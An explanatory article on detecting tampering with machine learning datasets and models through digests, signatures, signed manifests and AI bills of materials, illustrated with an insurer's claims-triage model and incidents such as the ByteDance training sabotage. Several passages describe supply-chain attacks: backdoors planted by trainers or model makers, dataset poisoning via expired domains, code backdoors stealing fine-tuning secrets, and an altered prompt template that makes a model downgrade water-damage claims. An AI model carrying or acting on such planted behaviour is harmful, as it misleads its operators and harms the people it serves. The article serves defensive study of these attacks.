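# Detecting tampering with machine learning datasets and models, and what provenance records cost during training

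## What can be altered, and how a record reveals it

A machine learning model reaches its users as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Smaller ones hold the configuration, which specifies how software arranges the weights into a network, and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces that a language model takes as input. Developing the model also involves training data, scripts, logs and published test results. An artifact is any of these files, or any set of them, whose integrity matters. Often one organisation collects the data, another trains a model on it, a website distributes the model, and a company adapts it for a product. Somebody can change a file at any handover without telling the next person.

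Provenance records document where an artifact came from and how it was made. Combined with standard cryptography, they let a recipient detect changes to the artifact. The approach comes from ordinary software, where one bad update can reach thousands of customers. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders put a Trojan horse into the update process of widely used network software, opening backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google applies its defences against such attacks to AI. It distinguishes attacks, in which someone deliberately alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are usually honest mistakes. Tampering is an attack, but the same checks also catch accidents such as incomplete downloads.

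### One model, from download to service

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that sorts claims letters by urgency. A team there downloads an open language model, whose weights anyone may copy, from a hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models and datasets. The team fine-tunes the model, meaning they train it further, on 40,000 of the company's letters, each of which a clerk has labeled by urgency. The team then hands the new weights, a configuration and a tokenizer to the department that runs the claims system.

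An outsider who controls part of the network can swap a file on its way from the maker to the hub, or from the hub to the team. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks models and datasets as they load into a graphics processor. The threats it considers include this attack, an intruder who takes over the hub, and one who changes files stored on the user's disks. An intruder at the hub is worse for the insurer because they can replace both the model and any checksum published beside it.

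An attacker may target the program code that often comes with a model instead of its weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that tampered model code alone can steal secrets such as API keys and personal identifiers from a victim's fine-tuning data, even when the victim works locally and offline. The insurer's claims letters are therefore at risk from a file that nobody on the team thinks of as part of the model.

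The letters themselves can also be corrupted. Someone could poison them before or while the team copies them into storage, a clerk with a grudge could mark urgent letters as routine, or an automatic labelling tool could have a bug. Chaudhuri and colleagues list all of these as supply chain risks. The team also changes the dataset for good reasons, such as dropping duplicates, filling in missing fields and converting formats, and each step produces a different dataset. Without a record of the steps the team meant to run, nobody can tell an honest edit from a dishonest one afterwards. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the metadata that tracks these steps "lineage".

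During fine-tuning, an insider, meaning anyone who can log in to the training machines, can change the script, the software libraries it uses, or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the partly trained model. If the insurer pays an outside firm to do the training, the firm can do all of this too, and it also has a commercial motive. It could train on half the letters and bill for all of them, or start from a cheaper base model. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only particular inputs trigger. A backdoored model sorts ordinary letters correctly, so it may well pass the insurer's acceptance test.

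When the model is handed over to the claims department, the small files deserve as much suspicion as the large weights file. An altered tokenizer feeds different numbers to the same weights, so the output degrades or shifts even though the weights are intact. Someone could also leave the model alone and edit the results file, changing 81 per cent accuracy to 91.

Finally, the organisation that published the open model may have built in the backdoor from the start. In that case, comparing files will find no discrepancy, because nobody changed the model after its release.

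### Digests, signatures and the records built on them

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short output of fixed length, called the digest. A toy version can be worked out by hand. The team's training settings include the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. It is written as the four characters 1e-5 (0.00001), which a computer stores as the numbers 49, 101, 45 and 53. The toy hash starts from zero and, for each character, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the character's number, and keeps only the last three digits. The totals are 49, 620, 265 and 268, so the digest is 268. If somebody changes the first character to make the rate 9e-5, nine times as large, the totals become 57, 868, 953 and 596, so the digest is 596. Anyone who noted 268 beforehand can see that the file has changed, without having kept a copy of it.

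| Settings | Running totals | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 49, 620, 265, 268 | 268 |
| 9e-5 | 57, 868, 953, 596 | 596 |
| 1e,T | 49, 620, 264, 268 | 268 |

The bottom row shows why nobody protects files this way. With only a thousand possible digests, a forger working by hand can quickly find a different text with the same digest, here the nonsense string 1e,T. A cryptographic hash function has to make this infeasible. According to Gan and Ghodsi, it must be difficult to find two inputs with the same output (collision resistance) or an input for a given output (preimage resistance). SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is four bytes or forty gigabytes. Many such functions process the input block by block and mix each result into the next, much as the toy function does, but with far better mixing.

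For a model made of several files, the team writes a manifest, which lists the files and their digests. A digest of the manifest then covers every file, so a check can detect a changed tokenizer or a missing file as readily as changed weights.

All of this assumes that the recipient has the right digest to compare against. If the digest is stored on the same hub as the file, whoever controls the hub can replace both. A digital signature lets the recipient detect such a replacement. The maker keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The maker computes a signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient then recomputes the digest from the file and checks the signature with the public key. Without the private key, nobody can produce a signature that passes. The recipient still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker, and signing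 tools such as Sigstore exist largely to tie keys to identities.

An attestation is a signed statement about a step in the work. For the insurer, it might record that running this script on this base model and these letters produced these weights, and include a digest of each. In the format that Gan and Ghodsi adopt from Sigstore, an inner layer lists the artifacts and their digests, a wrapper around it holds the signature, and an outer layer adds the certificate or public key that a verifier needs.

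An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is broader in scope. It is a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, base models, software, configuration and outputs. For ordinary software, Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish a bill of materials, which lists what is in a product, from signed provenance, which also records how its makers built it and resists tampering. An intruder can edit an unsigned bill of materials like any other file.

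A transparency log can help reveal the use of a stolen signing key. It is a public list of signed entries whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them without detection. If customers accept only signatures that appear in the log, a thief who signs a bad model with the insurer's key has to leave an entry there. The insurer can then spot a signature it never made, provided someone there is watching the log.

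The outside training firm poses a harder problem because it writes the attestation about its own work. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which software it loaded. If the firm trains inside one, the chip's signature gives the insurer evidence that the agreed script was loaded. The insurer then no longer depends wholly on the firm's word, but it has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Every scheme of this kind has a root of trust, a component that the verifier must trust without further proof. Gan and Ghodsi, for instance, assume that the machines that sign and verify are secure, and suggest isolated computing on the graphics processor as a way to relax that assumption for users.

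### The same file, the right signer, the right process

Calling a model "verified" can mean that its file is identical to some reference copy, that a known party vouches for it, or that its makers produced it the way they claim. A model can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, although people often treat them as a single property.

If the digest of the insurer's download matches the one on the hub, the team has the same file that the hub is offering, but an intruder may have put it there. If the signature verifies against the maker's key, the team knows who signed the file but not how they trained the model. A signed attestation about the training adds a named party's claim about how it was done, with digests that others can compare. How far the team can trust that claim depends on who could observe the training, because a dishonest training firm can sign a false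 account with a valid key.

The better test of the process is either evidence from a party that the trainer does not control, or re-derivation, which means running the job again from its declared inputs and comparing digests. For the insurer's chain the checks fall out like this:

| Who alters | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider in transit | Swaps the weights during download | A digest that the team obtained by another route |
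| Compromised hub | Replaces the weights and the digest beside them | The signature, checked against the maker's key |
| Insider | Edits a library on the training machine | A manifest that covers the software as well as the model; login records |
| Training provider | Trains on half the letters | Evidence from hardware it does not control; re-derivation |
| The model's own maker | Publishes and signs a backdoored model | No check of file or signature; perhaps tests of behaviour, or re-derivation |

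### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of sabotage in model training involved an insider, an intern on the commercial technology team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and confirmed that October that he had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, Fortune, 2024). The company called the rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said that its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed. The $10 million loss cited in headlines comes from social media posts.

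ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan. The court of first instance rejected that claim and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. ByteDance's appeal was still open in mid-October 2026. The former intern admits using a program to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times over ten days, but denies touching anyone else's experiments.

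Former colleagues allege much more extensive sabotage. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises their account, in which the sabotage ran from March to the end of July 2024 and hit two projects. They say training software and inputs were altered, while monitoring readings and file dates were left looking normal. The man they accuse rejects the word "poisoning", and no court has adopted their version.

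Retellings of the accusers' story disagree about whether anyone altered weights. The Huxiu commentary says noise was added to the weights of a text encoder, the component that converts captions into numbers for an image model. A longer article on the same site, *双面田柯宇：一次无法自圆其说的“行侠仗义”* (2026), says the noise was added to the encoder's stored output, and that training recovered once a colleague cleared the local copies and downloaded the original weights again. An unsigned open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleges that Tian also modified colleagues' trained weights. Detection depends on what was altered. If public weights have a published digest, comparing the local copy against it would have settled the matter in minutes instead of weeks. Output that a team computes for itself has no reference value unless the team recorded one at the time.

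Existing systems' failure to verify datasets and models seems to explain the ByteDance attack only partly, although Gan and Ghodsi cite it as an attack that this failure made possible. According to the open letter, the edits to the training software were inside containers, packaged software environments that the version-control system did not track. If so, signing every dataset and model would have left those edits in place. By the colleagues' account, the team found a suspect by examining the library code on one misbehaving machine and then its login records.

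### Datasets that are lists of links

Some large datasets contain only web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures or documents. When a domain name expires, anyone can register it. Carlini and colleagues, as Gan and Ghodsi report, found that the new owner of such a domain can change the hosted data at will and so poison the dataset. The attacker needs no access to the dataset's publisher or to the hub. A signature on the list remains valid after the content changes because the list itself stays the same.

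A digest of each linked file, recorded when the publisher compiled the list, would expose the swap. But the digest would also not match whenever an honest website resized a picture, and the user would have to discard that picture or accept it unchecked. Carlini and colleagues showed that the takeover is possible, not that an attacker had carried one out.

### How many cases involve altered weights

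The publicly documented incidents described above include no confirmed alterations of weights, and related cases add none. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the malicious models that users downloaded in 2023 and early 2024 as dangerous code posing as models, which could send out data or open a backdoor on the user's machine. In September 2024, an engineer in Beijing used old credentials to delete 89 terabytes of another department's training material and models. System staff noticed after 17 hours, and a court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison, as Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做內鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reported. Because the files were deleted rather than altered, staff could notice the loss without checking a digest.

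In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security vendor Zentera Systems, likewise says that most active incidents hit developers' everyday tools and public package repositories. Manipulated weights, he says, still appear mostly in research and conference demonstrations. As an example of a live attack, he cites a campaign in which criminals register package names that AI coding assistants have made up, then wait for someone to install the packages.

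This is one executive's impression, not a census of 2025 and 2026. There is also reason to expect that altered weights are undercounted. Malicious code has to do something on a machine, such as open a connection, and security staff look for that. Altered weights may only make a model slightly worse, or wrong on a few inputs, and an organisation that kept no digest of the original weights has little chance of detecting the change.

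## Signing the files of a model or dataset

Signing a model gives everyone who later handles it a reference to check it against. For the insurer, the time to sign is when fine-tuning ends and the team has a folder of files ready for the claims department.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over a list of all the files rather than a separate signature for each. If the team signed each file separately, a recipient would have to fetch and check several signatures, and could end up with files from different releases. For example, last year's tokenizer and this year's weights would both pass the check because the team signed both, but the model would misread the letters.

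### From a folder to a signed list

The signing program lists every file in the folder and computes a digest of each. One such program is model-signing, an open-source Python library. Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer launched its stable version in April 2025. The library uses SHA-256 unless the user picks another hash function, according to its documentation (Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*). By default it stops with an error at a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere. It can also cut big files into one-gigabyte pieces and hash them in parallel, which saves time but makes the list longer.

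Listing each file's digest also lets recipients check only the files they need. Hubs often offer the same model in several file formats, and a recipient may need only one.

Next the program puts the list, or manifest, into a canonical form with a fixed order and layout, so that differences in spacing do not change its digest. The program can also compute a root digest for the whole model, so that other documents can refer to it by a single value. It then signs the manifest and writes the signature to a separate file. This detached signature leaves the model files unchanged and works with any format, whereas a signature inside the weights file would require a change to every format in use. Finally, the team publishes the signature beside the model. If the team signs through Sigstore, a free set of signing services, a public log also records the signing.

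For the insurer's model, a shortened manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "claims-triage-v1", "digest": { "sha256": "5b1e09c4..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes"]
    },
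    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",         "digest": "a91f40d7..." },
      { "name": "model.safetensors",   "digest": "07c3be52..." },
      { "name": "prompt_template.txt", "digest": "e4480b1a..." },
      { "name": "results.json",        "digest": "39d2f6c8..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",      "digest": "c05a7713..." },
      { "name": "triage.py",           "digest": "81be24f9..." }
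    ]
  }
}
```

These digests are made up and shortened; a real SHA-256 digest is written with 64 characters. The weights are in model.safetensors. The prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds each letter when the model reads it. The wrapper, triage.py, is a small program that fills in the template and passes the model's answer to the claims system. The digest near the top, under "subject", is the root digest.

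### The statement, the envelope and the bundle

The text above is an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for claims about software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as having a subject, the artifact the claim concerns, and a predicate, which holds the claim. Programs use the predicate type to determine how to read the predicate, so the team can make different kinds of claims about the same model in the same format.

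CoSAI sorts such claims into three categories. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. If the insurer's team signs the statement that its model reached 81 per cent accuracy, changing the figure to 91 later would invalidate the signature. CoSAI's remedy for false claims is for recipients to decide whom to believe and to stop trusting anyone they catch lying.

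The library's documents disagree about where the statement lists the files, and the position affects how they might be checked. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the reference documentation, places the list in the predicate, as above. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the introductory page for the same version, describes each file as a separate subject. The second layout could lead a program to take the files one by one and check only whether each digest appears among the subjects. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a note attached to a code change, the developers acknowledged that such a check can miss a renamed or deleted file, or two files with swapped names. For example, if the insurer had one template for motor claims and another for injury claims, and their names were swapped, both digests would still be on the list. Only a comparison of the complete list, including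 names, would expose the change.

The statement goes inside an envelope in a format called Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format*, documentation for a tool that builds software, describes the envelope as an object that holds the encoded statement and one or more signatures. The encoding makes the statement safe to transmit but does not hide its contents. If the insurer named its letter files after its customers, anyone with the signature could read the names.

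The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, which adds the certificate or public key. Richer formats exist for each layer, but CoSAI judged that the alternative manifest formats offer more than a signature needs and that the alternative envelope formats are harder to implement.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body for the security of open-source software, made this combination of layers a common format in its OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the library as a reference implementation that other programs can replace. An OMS signature is always a Sigstore bundle, even if the signer never uses Sigstore's services. A company can sign with a plain key of its own, and any OMS tool can still read the resulting file.

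### Three ways to hold the signing key

The simplest arrangement is a long-lived key pair. The team generates it once, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the claims department. If someone steals a copy of the private key, they can make signatures that are indistinguishable from the team's. A signature alone carries no trustworthy date, so the team cannot show which signatures it made before the theft. It has to tell every recipient to stop trusting the key, then sign all its models again with a new one. Keeping the key inside a dedicated hardware device makes copying much harder, although someone with access to the device can still use it to sign.

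Hugging Face has long let developers sign uploads with GPG, an older tool that uses long-lived keys, but few do. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect this is because managing keys is too much work and too easy to get wrong. They also note that signing slows the upload.

In a certificate chain, an authority signs a certificate that links the public key to the insurer. A higher authority may vouch for the first, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the recipient already trusts. The insurer can then replace its key without contacting every recipient. If the key is stolen, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if recipients check for revocations. Recipients also have to trust every authority in the chain not to issue a certificate in the insurer's name to somebody else.

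The recipient also has to obtain the root certificate. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue with a certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download that certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled the service could replace all three. A careful user would get the certificate by another route and keep it for later downloads.

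Sigstore's own method replaces the stored key with a login. When a member of the team signs, the program opens a login page from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account, and its log records the signing event. A recipient specifies the account and login provider they expect, and the library checks the certificate and the log entry against them. An automated job can also sign, and its certificate names the job instead of a person. In April 2025 Google recommended this method as the default, mainly because developers have no long-lived secret to store or replace.

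A thief gains little from the key, because its certificate soon expires, so the account is a better target. Someone who logs in as the insurer's engineer can produce a signature that passes every check, but that signature will appear in the log. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool to do this for them.

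| Method | Whom the recipient has to trust | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The maker, to guard the key; whoever supplied the public key | The thief can sign until every recipient drops the key |
| Certificate chain | The maker and every authority in the chain | The issuer can revoke the certificate, but recipients have to check for that |
| Short-lived certificate tied to a login | The login provider, the certificate issuer and the log's operator | A stolen key soon becomes useless; a stolen account still signs, but leaves log entries |

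Google also says that the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different versions of what looks like the same model. That claim seems too strong, because a dishonest maker could sign two versions and send one of them to a single customer. Both signatures would appear in the log, but the attack would be discovered only if somebody noticed the second signature and asked about it.

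Public logging does not suit every organisation. An insurer, for example, may not want to make public which employee signed which internal model and when. It can run a private copy of Sigstore or use one of the other two methods, as can organisations whose machines have no internet connection.

A signature cannot reveal changes made to the files before they were signed, however the keys are managed. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could change the model between the end of training and its publication. It also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as a case of a leaked signing key, but the intruders tampered with the update process itself, so the attack is a better argument for early signing. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so that signature alone would not expose a change made earlier inside the company.

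### What the signature covers

The signer decides which files go on the list, and this choice affects the insurer more than the choice of key. Suppose the team signs only model.safetensors because it considers the weights to be the model. Someone could then add a sentence to the prompt template telling the model to treat all letters about water damage as routine. The signature would still verify because the weights hadn't changed, and a customer with a flooded house would have to wait for help. The configuration and the tokenizer are just as exposed. The wrapper is even riskier to leave unsigned because it is a program, and Li and colleagues showed in their work on stolen fine-tuning data how much harm altered model code can do on its own.

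Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested tampering on five recent language and vision-language models, assuming that signatures covered weights, containers or packages but not wrapper and metadata files. The tampering still reached the user in most cases. They argue that a signature over the full bundle would block it "by construction". They did not measure this, but the reasoning appears sound, because a changed file would no longer match its digest on the signed list.

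Signing the complete bundle protects recipients only if they require the original maker's signature. Someone who downloads a model, alters its template and publishes the result under a similar name can sign the altered bundle with a valid signature of their own.

Signers can reasonably leave out some files. By default, the model-signing library skips the files that git, a version-control system, uses internally, and it lets the signer exclude others, such as a README. In December 2025 ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the project, proposed excluding signature and attestation files too, because adding an attestation to the folder would otherwise break the original signature. Excluding a file is safe only if no program that runs the model reads it. Sigstore's documentation tells users to apply the same settings when signing and checking. A recipient who ignores more files than the signer did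 leaves some signed files unchecked.

Even a complete manifest covers only the files in the folder. It does not cover the libraries that load the model, the server's settings, or the training software, which was the alleged target of tampering at ByteDance.

### Datasets and derived models

Datasets can go through the same process. Maruseac and colleagues include them among the artifacts that an OMS signature can represent, but the work has concentrated on models. In April 2025, Google described datasets as a future extension, and that September CoSAI wrote that its approach would apply to them once the software was in place.

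If each of the insurer's 40,000 letters is a separate file, the manifest has 40,000 entries and takes up about five megabytes, at roughly 130 bytes per entry. If the team packs the letters into one file, the manifest is tiny, but the team can't tell from a failed check which letter changed. The manifest also needs to include the clerks' urgency labels, since a changed label can harm training as much as a changed letter. The team needs to sign every new version of the dataset, even one that adds a single letter.

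A derived model needs its own signature too. Fine-tuning a model or compressing it by quantisation changes the weights, so the original maker's signature no longer matches. CoSAI proposes chaining signatures. The insurer signs its new model and refers, in the signed record, to the base model it started from. An investigator can later follow the chain back to the base model. If the base model turns out to contain a backdoor, the insurer can also find out which of its models inherited it.

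### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has the clearest record of signing among model publishers. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue, and it claims to be the first major model hub to do so. Each signed model's page shows a "Signed" badge, but the hub itself supplies the badge, so users get independent evidence only by checking the signature.

IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, using an IBM identity and IBM's own login service, so recipients rely on IBM for the login as well as the model. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses. Google announced version 1.0 of the signing library as stable, but the package listing for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, still classified it as alpha software.

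CoSAI suggests that hubs check each model between upload and download, and reject any with an invalid signature or with files missing from the manifest. In April 2025, Google planned to build the library into hub upload systems and machine learning frameworks. A malicious hub can alter a model and delete its signature, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of such alteration holds only for recipients who refuse unsigned models. A hub could also serve an old version that the maker signed but that has known faults.

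Kliukovkin (2026) describes both weaknesses in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how models reach the machines that run them. He found that publishers do sign models, but wrote that enforcement during download "remains manual". Red Hat ships a Sigstore component that can check signed models before selected services start, but it has no information about how the model reached the machine. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to the download step in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. As of July 2026, KServe's community was still reviewing the proposal.

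CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs a model as a sealed package, so that recipients can tell who made it and whether it has changed. The second also links each model to the ones it came from. At the third, signed records describe how the organisation developed the model, and software checks them against the recipient's rules. NVIDIA and IBM mainly offer the first level, by their own descriptions. The third requires details of the data, software and training process, which a list of file digests does not contain.

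## Writing the AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials can hold details that a list of file digests leaves out, such as which letters the insurer trained its model on, which base model it started from and which software it used for training. Many people read it for reasons unrelated to tampering. The insurer's lawyers look for licences, and its risk officers want to know what the model is for and where it fails. Security staff want the list of software libraries so that when somebody discovers a flaw in one, they can find every model that depends on it.

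A reader who suspects tampering needs only a digest for each artifact, a version that identifies the reference copy to compare it with, and links from the weights to the data, code and base model that produced them. Suppose the team learns in March that a clerk mislabelled a batch of letters the previous autumn. It can use the links to look up which models it trained on that version of the dataset, which it couldn't do from the digests alone, even if they were all correct.

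### An entry for the claims model

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two widely used formats for software bills of materials, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations. CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, and now covers models and datasets as well as programs.

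The format's website offers a sample entry for an invented text-to-speech model. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* links that model to its base model and its training data, but gives no digest for any of them. A recipient could read where the model supposedly came from and could not check a single file. Here is the same pattern for the insurer, with digests added:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
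  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "claims-model",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "claims-triage",
      "version": "1",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "07c3be52..." } ],
      "licenses": [ { "license": { "name": "Internal use only" } } ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
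            "name": "open-base-model",
            "version": "2.0",
            "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e19d47b0..." } ]
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "claims-letters" } ] },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [ { "type": "accuracy", "value": "81%" } ]
        },
        "considerations": { "useCases": [ "Sorting claims letters by urgency" ] }
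      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "claims-letters",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "Labelled claims letters",
      "version": "3",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "6fa2c8d3..." } ],
      "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" } ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The digests are again invented and shortened, and the one for the weights matches the signed manifest. The "bom-ref" line gives each component a label within the document, and the model's entry uses that label to point to the letters. "Ancestors" names the base model. A recipient can check less of this than the layout suggests:

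| Field | What a recipient can check | What rests on the insurer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the model | The weights they received have this digest | That the recorded training produced these weights |
| Ancestor and its digest | A copy of the base model has this digest | That fine-tuning started from it |
| Dataset link and digest | A copy of the letters has this digest | That the team trained on these letters and no others |
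| Accuracy | The figure, if they have the test letters and run the test again | The figure, if they do not |
| Licence | Whether the base model's own licence allows it | That no other restrictions apply |
| Version, intended use | Nothing in the files | All of it |

Recording the digest of confidential letters ties the insurer to one version of the data, even though nobody outside the insurer can recompute it. If a regulator later demands the letters, the insurer cannot hand over a cleaned-up set unnoticed, because its digest would not match the recorded one.

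The model's digest in this entry covers only the weights file. To cover the tokenizer, the prompt template and the wrapper, the team could list each as a separate component (CycloneDX has a property that marks a component as a tokenizer) or have the record refer to the signed manifest, which already includes those files.

The record needs a signature too. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can forge an unsigned record or insert a malicious component into it. They extend CycloneDX for secure research environments, where analysts work on sensitive data such as health records. Their extra fields hold digests of the model, the software container that ran the job, and the results. The field for training data describes the source and its access conditions but has no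 digest. An investigator could use such a record to show that a model file had changed since the job, but would need other evidence to show that a training file had.

### CycloneDX, SPDX and TAIBOM

CycloneDX 1.7 can hold more evidence about training than the short entry uses. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) includes a part called "formulation", which describes the steps used to make a component. It can hold both a declared version, for anyone who wants to repeat the work, and an observed version of what happened. If the training firm agreed to use 40,000 letters and a log shows 20,000, the two versions would differ, unless the firm wrote both and made them match.

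The standard also has "citations", which name the person or tool that supplied a piece of information, so a reader can tell whether someone copied a figure from a web page or a measuring program wrote it. Authors can mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown, which helps an investigator determine whether an unlisted library was really absent. But the standard defines no mechanism for enforcing accuracy or completeness, so a valid CycloneDX file can be entirely wrong.

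SPDX is a Linux Foundation project known for its standard list of open-source licences. Version 3.0 has an AI profile, a set of fields for describing models. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) write that SPDX treats a dataset like any other file, with a name, a licence and a checksum, and has no way to record the dataset's role in training or to connect code with the weights it produced. That seems too harsh on version 3.0, which has a separate profile for datasets and a relationship type that lets an SPDX author declare, though not prove, that a model was trained on one.

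Safronov and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, designed TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), which builds the whole record around signed links. In outline, the insurer's team would first sign a record of the labelled letters, with their digest, location, licence and time of access. If it had several datasets, it would group them in a "DataPack". It would also sign a record of the training code, which would refer to the code's software bill of materials and to any publicly known flaws in the code.

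When training ends, a record called "TrainedSystem" links the data and the code to the weights they produced. The weights have their own digest and signature. Another record, "InferenceSystem", combines the configuration with the code that runs the finished model for the claims department. Because every record carries signed digests and points back to its sources, a checker can start from the running system and work backwards to the letters. If someone has changed an urgency label since the team signed the dataset, the digest of the letters no longer matches and the check fails. The team can also trace the records forwards, so if someone reports a flaw in a training library, it can list the models it trained with that library.

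Safronov and colleagues credit TAIBOM with detecting data poisoning, but its signatures, like any others, can reveal only changes made after signing. Labels that a clerk had already falsified would pass verification. A dishonest training firm could also sign a "TrainedSystem" record that lists data it never used. TAIBOM's designers caution that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

The TAIBOM paper compares TAIBOM with other formats on features, without an experiment, and it undersells CycloneDX. The sample entry on the CycloneDX website links a model to its dataset, and the formulation field exists to describe workflows, yet the paper says CycloneDX has no systematic way to bind datasets to particular models and no explicit model of a workflow. TAIBOM has a narrower advantage that still matters for detecting tampering. Its design makes digests and signatures part of the records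 and connects them through the whole pipeline, while a CycloneDX author can leave them out, as the website's sample does.

### The G7 guidance and European law

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a common list of 50 elements that an AI bill of materials should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The elements are in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. CISA took part for the United States, and the European Commission collaborated. The agencies say that the elements "are not mandatory".

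Four of the 50 elements concern digests or signatures: the record author's signature, the model's digest, the algorithm used to compute it, and the dataset's digest. Most of the rest are for readers who are not checking for tampering, and include licences, the kinds of input and output the model handles (such as text, audio or images), the sensitivity of the data, known limitations and the intended area of application.

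Two less obvious elements would help an investigator judge the record. One identifies the record's author separately from the model's producer, because an outsider may have written it. The other, "generation context", gives the stage at which the record was written, such as before or after the software was built. A record written a year after training deserves less trust about what happened during training, and this element lets a reader notice the delay.

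The guidance leaves gaps in detecting tampering. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts" as the model's digest. The insurer could therefore hash only the weights and leave its prompt template open to undetected tampering. An author without access to the file may enter the digest as unknown. The guidance puts lineage (which earlier model this one came from) in the model's description, and no element requires a signed link between the digests of the data, the code and the resulting weights. The agencies also concede that a bill of materials cannot secure a supply chain by itself and has to supply data to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

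In July 2026 CISA and its partners updated the general list for all software, which dates from 2021, adding component digests and an author's signature but deliberately nothing specific to AI. The digest is of an executable file, and authors may leave out files that contain no code. That is sensible for ordinary software, but for the insurer it could mean a record that covers triage.py and omits the letters, perhaps even the weights. According to CISA, a signature assures the recipient that the record arrived as its author created it, but does not cover whether the record is accurate or complete.

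According to CISA, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The EU AI Act has different documentation requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in its briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the G7 guidance could help companies meet at least some of them.

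The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation that covers, among other things, the training data, its origin, how people labelled and cleaned it, and any third-party pre-trained models. The people responsible must date and sign test reports, but with an ordinary signature rather than a cryptographic one. The Act does not require a machine-readable bill of materials or digests of datasets or weights, so a provider could describe its data honestly and at length without giving anyone a way to detect later changes. A separate article requires suitable measures against threats such as data and model poisoning, and these measures could include digests.

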